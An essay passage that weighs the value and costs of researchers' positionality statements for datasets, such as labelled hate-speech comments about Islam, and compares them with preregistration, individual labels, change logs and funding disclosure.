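Two hypothetical papers present the same 4,000 comments about Islam, labelled "criticism" or "hate". The guidelines, annotators and labels are also the same. The first paper's three authors are all Muslim, and none of the second paper's authors is. A model would learn the same thing from either dataset, so a user who considers the first paper's dataset more accurate must be mistaken.

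In practice, users don't know everything about how a dataset was made. So suppose instead that only the published descriptions of the two datasets are the same. The authors' religion could then be evidence about something the papers don't mention, such as whether the guidelines cover coded insults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of all-Muslim teams and 40% of teams without Muslims would forget these insults. Users would then have good reason to be more suspicious of the dataset made by the team without Muslims.

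She could also search both datasets for coded insults she knows and check their labels. Suppose this check finds the problem nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. If both datasets pass, the probability that the guidelines omitted the insults falls from 40% to about 6% for the second team, and from 20% to about 2% for the first. The gap between the teams shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 4, and the user learns much more from the labels than from the authors' religion.

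Real users don't have those starting percentages either. In the ModelCitizens dataset, non-Muslim annotators who rated statements about Muslims overlooked harm about as often as they exaggerated it. A user who knows only that a team has no Muslim members can't safely guess whether its labels are wrong, or in which direction.

A statement is more helpful if it explains how the team's background affected the data. In the example of the two identical datasets, the second team might write, "None of us recognised three of the insults, so our annotators labelled most of the 60 comments containing them as criticism." Users of the first dataset need the same warning, because it has the same 60 comments with the same labels. But its Muslim authors may never have thought to check, or may have assumed that they would recognise any insult. A user who trusted the first team because of who they are would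 then be less well informed than a user of the second dataset.

The warning would still be useful without the words "none of us recognised". Those words mainly help someone planning another dataset, who learns to consult people who know the insults. Such a disclosure matters more to users when the authors labelled the comments themselves, because the authors' background is then also the annotators'. It also matters when authors select material by personal judgment and can't explain the selection, as with Karhulahti's ethnographer.

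A list of the author's identities is easy to get right but tells users little. Explaining how those identities affected the work requires self-knowledge that Rose and Savolainen doubt authors have. *Improving transparency in conservation social science research* recommends that authors ask which of their attributes may have shaped their decisions and results, and focus on the most relevant ones. That should shorten the list, though authors can still choose the wrong attributes.

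### Who pays for disclosure

Massoud (2022), in *The price of positionality*, recalls a 2008 job interview in which a law professor asked about his immigration from Sudan, his childhood and the languages he grew up speaking, but never about his research. Massoud knew that American law prohibited some of the questions, but he answered because he needed the job. A journal that requests a statement has similar power over an author who needs the publication, even if the statement is officially optional.

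Massoud thinks that positionality statements can make research more valid but that a few people bear most of the burden of writing them. In socio-legal studies, those most likely to disclose their positions are women, ethnic minorities or both. According to Glessmer's summary of Massoud's article, the burdens include reliving painful experiences and having colleagues discuss the author's identity more than her theory. Massoud proposes that all scholars disclose their positions.

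Universal disclosure would spread the work of writing statements more evenly, but not the risk, since a heterosexual man loses nothing by stating his sexuality. If almost all authors stated theirs, readers would also draw conclusions about those who didn't.

Glessmer also summarises a 2024 comment by Oswald on researchers who would have to "out" themselves or other people in a positionality statement. A disabled researcher may fear that disclosure will hurt her chances of getting her next job, and a gay researcher could face prison in some countries. Oswald blames journals and reviewers who demand disclosure without acknowledging their own power, and wants them to use that power to protect authors at risk.

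Collective disclosure, which the University of Michigan suggests, gives little protection to a team of two or to an author whose photograph is on her university's website. Glessmer (2025) and a colleague propose a safer approach, in which all researchers think about their identity but publish only its implications for the work. They note that disclosure can be dangerous and that European data protection law covers personal information. Under their proposal, a gay dataset builder could write that the guidelines include six insults missing from standard lists without saying how he knew them, and readers would lose very little.

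Savolainen and colleagues also worry that positionality statements could make review less impartial. In the UnHerd article, Savolainen recalls learning as a student that an editor had considered his essay only because he shared a name with an established writer. Anonymous review protects authors from this sort of favouritism, and a statement could bring it back. Glessmer's summary of *Positionality and Its Problems* also mentions the risk that authors will emphasise or invent identities to get published.

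Conferences can avoid the first problem by keeping statements away from reviewers, as FAccT advised authors to do for 2026. Massoud, as Glessmer summarises him, questions why readers need the statement if reviewers can judge the paper without it. One answer is that reviewers decide whether a dataset deserves publication, while users decide whether it suits a particular purpose.

### Critics who favour reflexivity

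Gani and Khan (2024), writing about international relations in *Positionality Statements as a Function of Coloniality*, don't share Savolainen's confidence in impartial science. They support reflexivity when researchers use it to criticise their discipline or change harmful practices, but they object to public declarations of positionality, particularly those in which white researchers acknowledge their racial privilege.

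Gani and Khan trace positionality statements to anthropology, where they were meant to make white researchers' study of people who weren't white more ethical. They think the statements still reflect that origin. In their view, a researcher who declares her privilege also defines the people she studies as lacking it, and returns the focus to herself. She may gain authority by appearing honest and self-critical, feel less guilty, and protect herself from criticism by raising the subject first and on her own terms. A woman of colour who makes a similar disclosure may find that colleagues take her less seriously.

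One of Gani and Khan's examples involves a claim to be close to the people being portrayed. A drama company giving diversity training at a British university portrayed a student from Hong Kong as timid and submissive until a white feminist classmate changed her mind about women's rights. Several tutors who were women of colour objected to the stereotype. The director answered that 90 students in Hong Kong had already seen the sketch and hadn't complained. Gani and Khan argue that he used those students to shield himself from criticism, and overlooked how hard it might have been for them to object.

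Dataset builders can likewise make criticism harder by saying only that they "worked closely with the community". Readers can better judge that claim if the builders report how many people they consulted, what those people objected to and what changed as a result. For example, if four of eleven people rejected a category and the builders say they kept it anyway, readers have a specific decision to criticise.

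Gani and Khan's historical argument is weaker than their examples, because a practice with colonial origins can acquire a different use. They rely mainly on the experiences of people of colour, which are good evidence that positionality statements can have the effects they describe, but not of how common those effects are. Their criticism also applies much better to statements like "we acknowledge our privilege as white researchers" than to ones like "none of us reads Punjabi".

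In *Complicity or accountability*, Subramani (2026) makes a related argument about global health and bioethics. Subramani's first reaction to a list of privileged identities is "so, what?" A privileged author may use such a list to perform self-awareness, or to confess and feel innocent, while keeping control of the funding and the research agenda. Subramani also objects that lists make people seem either privileged or oppressed, when the same person can have power at her university and face discrimination because of her gender. Accountability may require researchers to step back from a position, or not to do the research.

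Savolainen also accuses authors of performing, but he thinks they do it to signal loyalty to social-justice politics. Both he and Subramani infer motives from short texts. The CHI review suggests a more mundane explanation for many thin statements: authors treat them as a formality.

Some researchers have read these criticisms and still disclose their positionality. *Capturing pregnancy recognition trajectories*, a quantitative paper on data from four African countries, includes a reflexivity statement in which the researchers cite Gani and Khan and acknowledge the statement's limits. They report that the lead author did not help design the two original projects or collect their data, and that one co-author, who led the Nigerian project, is Nigerian and drew on her experience of living there. All of the researchers work at British or American institutions. Readers can use the information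 about who collected the data whether or not they consider the statement a confession.

### Other ways to inform readers

Much of what a good statement tells a dataset's users could reach them by other means:

| Practice | What users could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Positionality statement | Nobody who wrote the guidelines speaks the dialect | Anything the authors haven't noticed or prefer not to say |
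| Preregistration | The builders changed the rule for combining votes after seeing the labels | A bad category that was in the plan from the start |
| Individual labels | Two annotators out of five called the comment toxic | An answer that the form didn't offer |
| Funding disclosure | A company that sells moderation software paid for the labels | Interests and assumptions unrelated to money |

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. Readers can then compare the plan with what the dataset's builders did, which positionality statements barely help them do. Karhulahti suggests combining the two by having researchers state relevant parts of their position in the plan. But preregistration, like a positionality statement, can also impress readers. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* measured how much people trusted a fictional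 study, and let participants decide whether that meant "valid", "reliable" or "reproducible". As with Dr Lohr, more trust is an improvement only if the work deserves it.

Individual labels are the most useful of the four for learning how annotators read the items, and a user doesn't have to rely on the builders' opinion of themselves. But the labels can't show why the annotation form offered only those answers. To learn that, the user needs an account of how the builders chose the categories.

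In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) analysed 919 publications that cite a 2019 article on reliability in qualitative human-computer interaction research, and read some of them closely. They worry that researchers may come to rely on disclosing identities or calculating agreement between coders as routine signs of rigour. They propose "generative reflexivity", in which researchers show how they arrived at their interpretation and remain humble about it.

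Dataset builders could keep a dated log of changes to the guidelines. An entry might read, "12 March: added 'unclear' after annotators disagreed about sarcasm; the client asked us to remove it on 20 March." The log takes little time if the builders write it as they go, and it shows the client's influence as well as their own. It can't include alternatives that nobody considered, so a sentence about who was missing from the team would still add useful information.

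Funding disclosures, like positionality statements, tell readers about the people behind the work. They would also fail the test of the two identical datasets, because a company's payment can't make one less accurate than the other. But an author can list her payments correctly without knowing whether they influenced her. Glessmer reports that Savolainen and colleagues make a similar contrast, saying that journals require financial disclosure because they consider money too strong a motive to leave to self-reflection. Funding disclosures are also easier to use because, as Bero and Grundy stress, the influence of money is predictable. A user who learns that the moderation company paid for the labels knows to check whether they favour its product, whereas learning that the lead author is a woman doesn't tell the user which labels to check.
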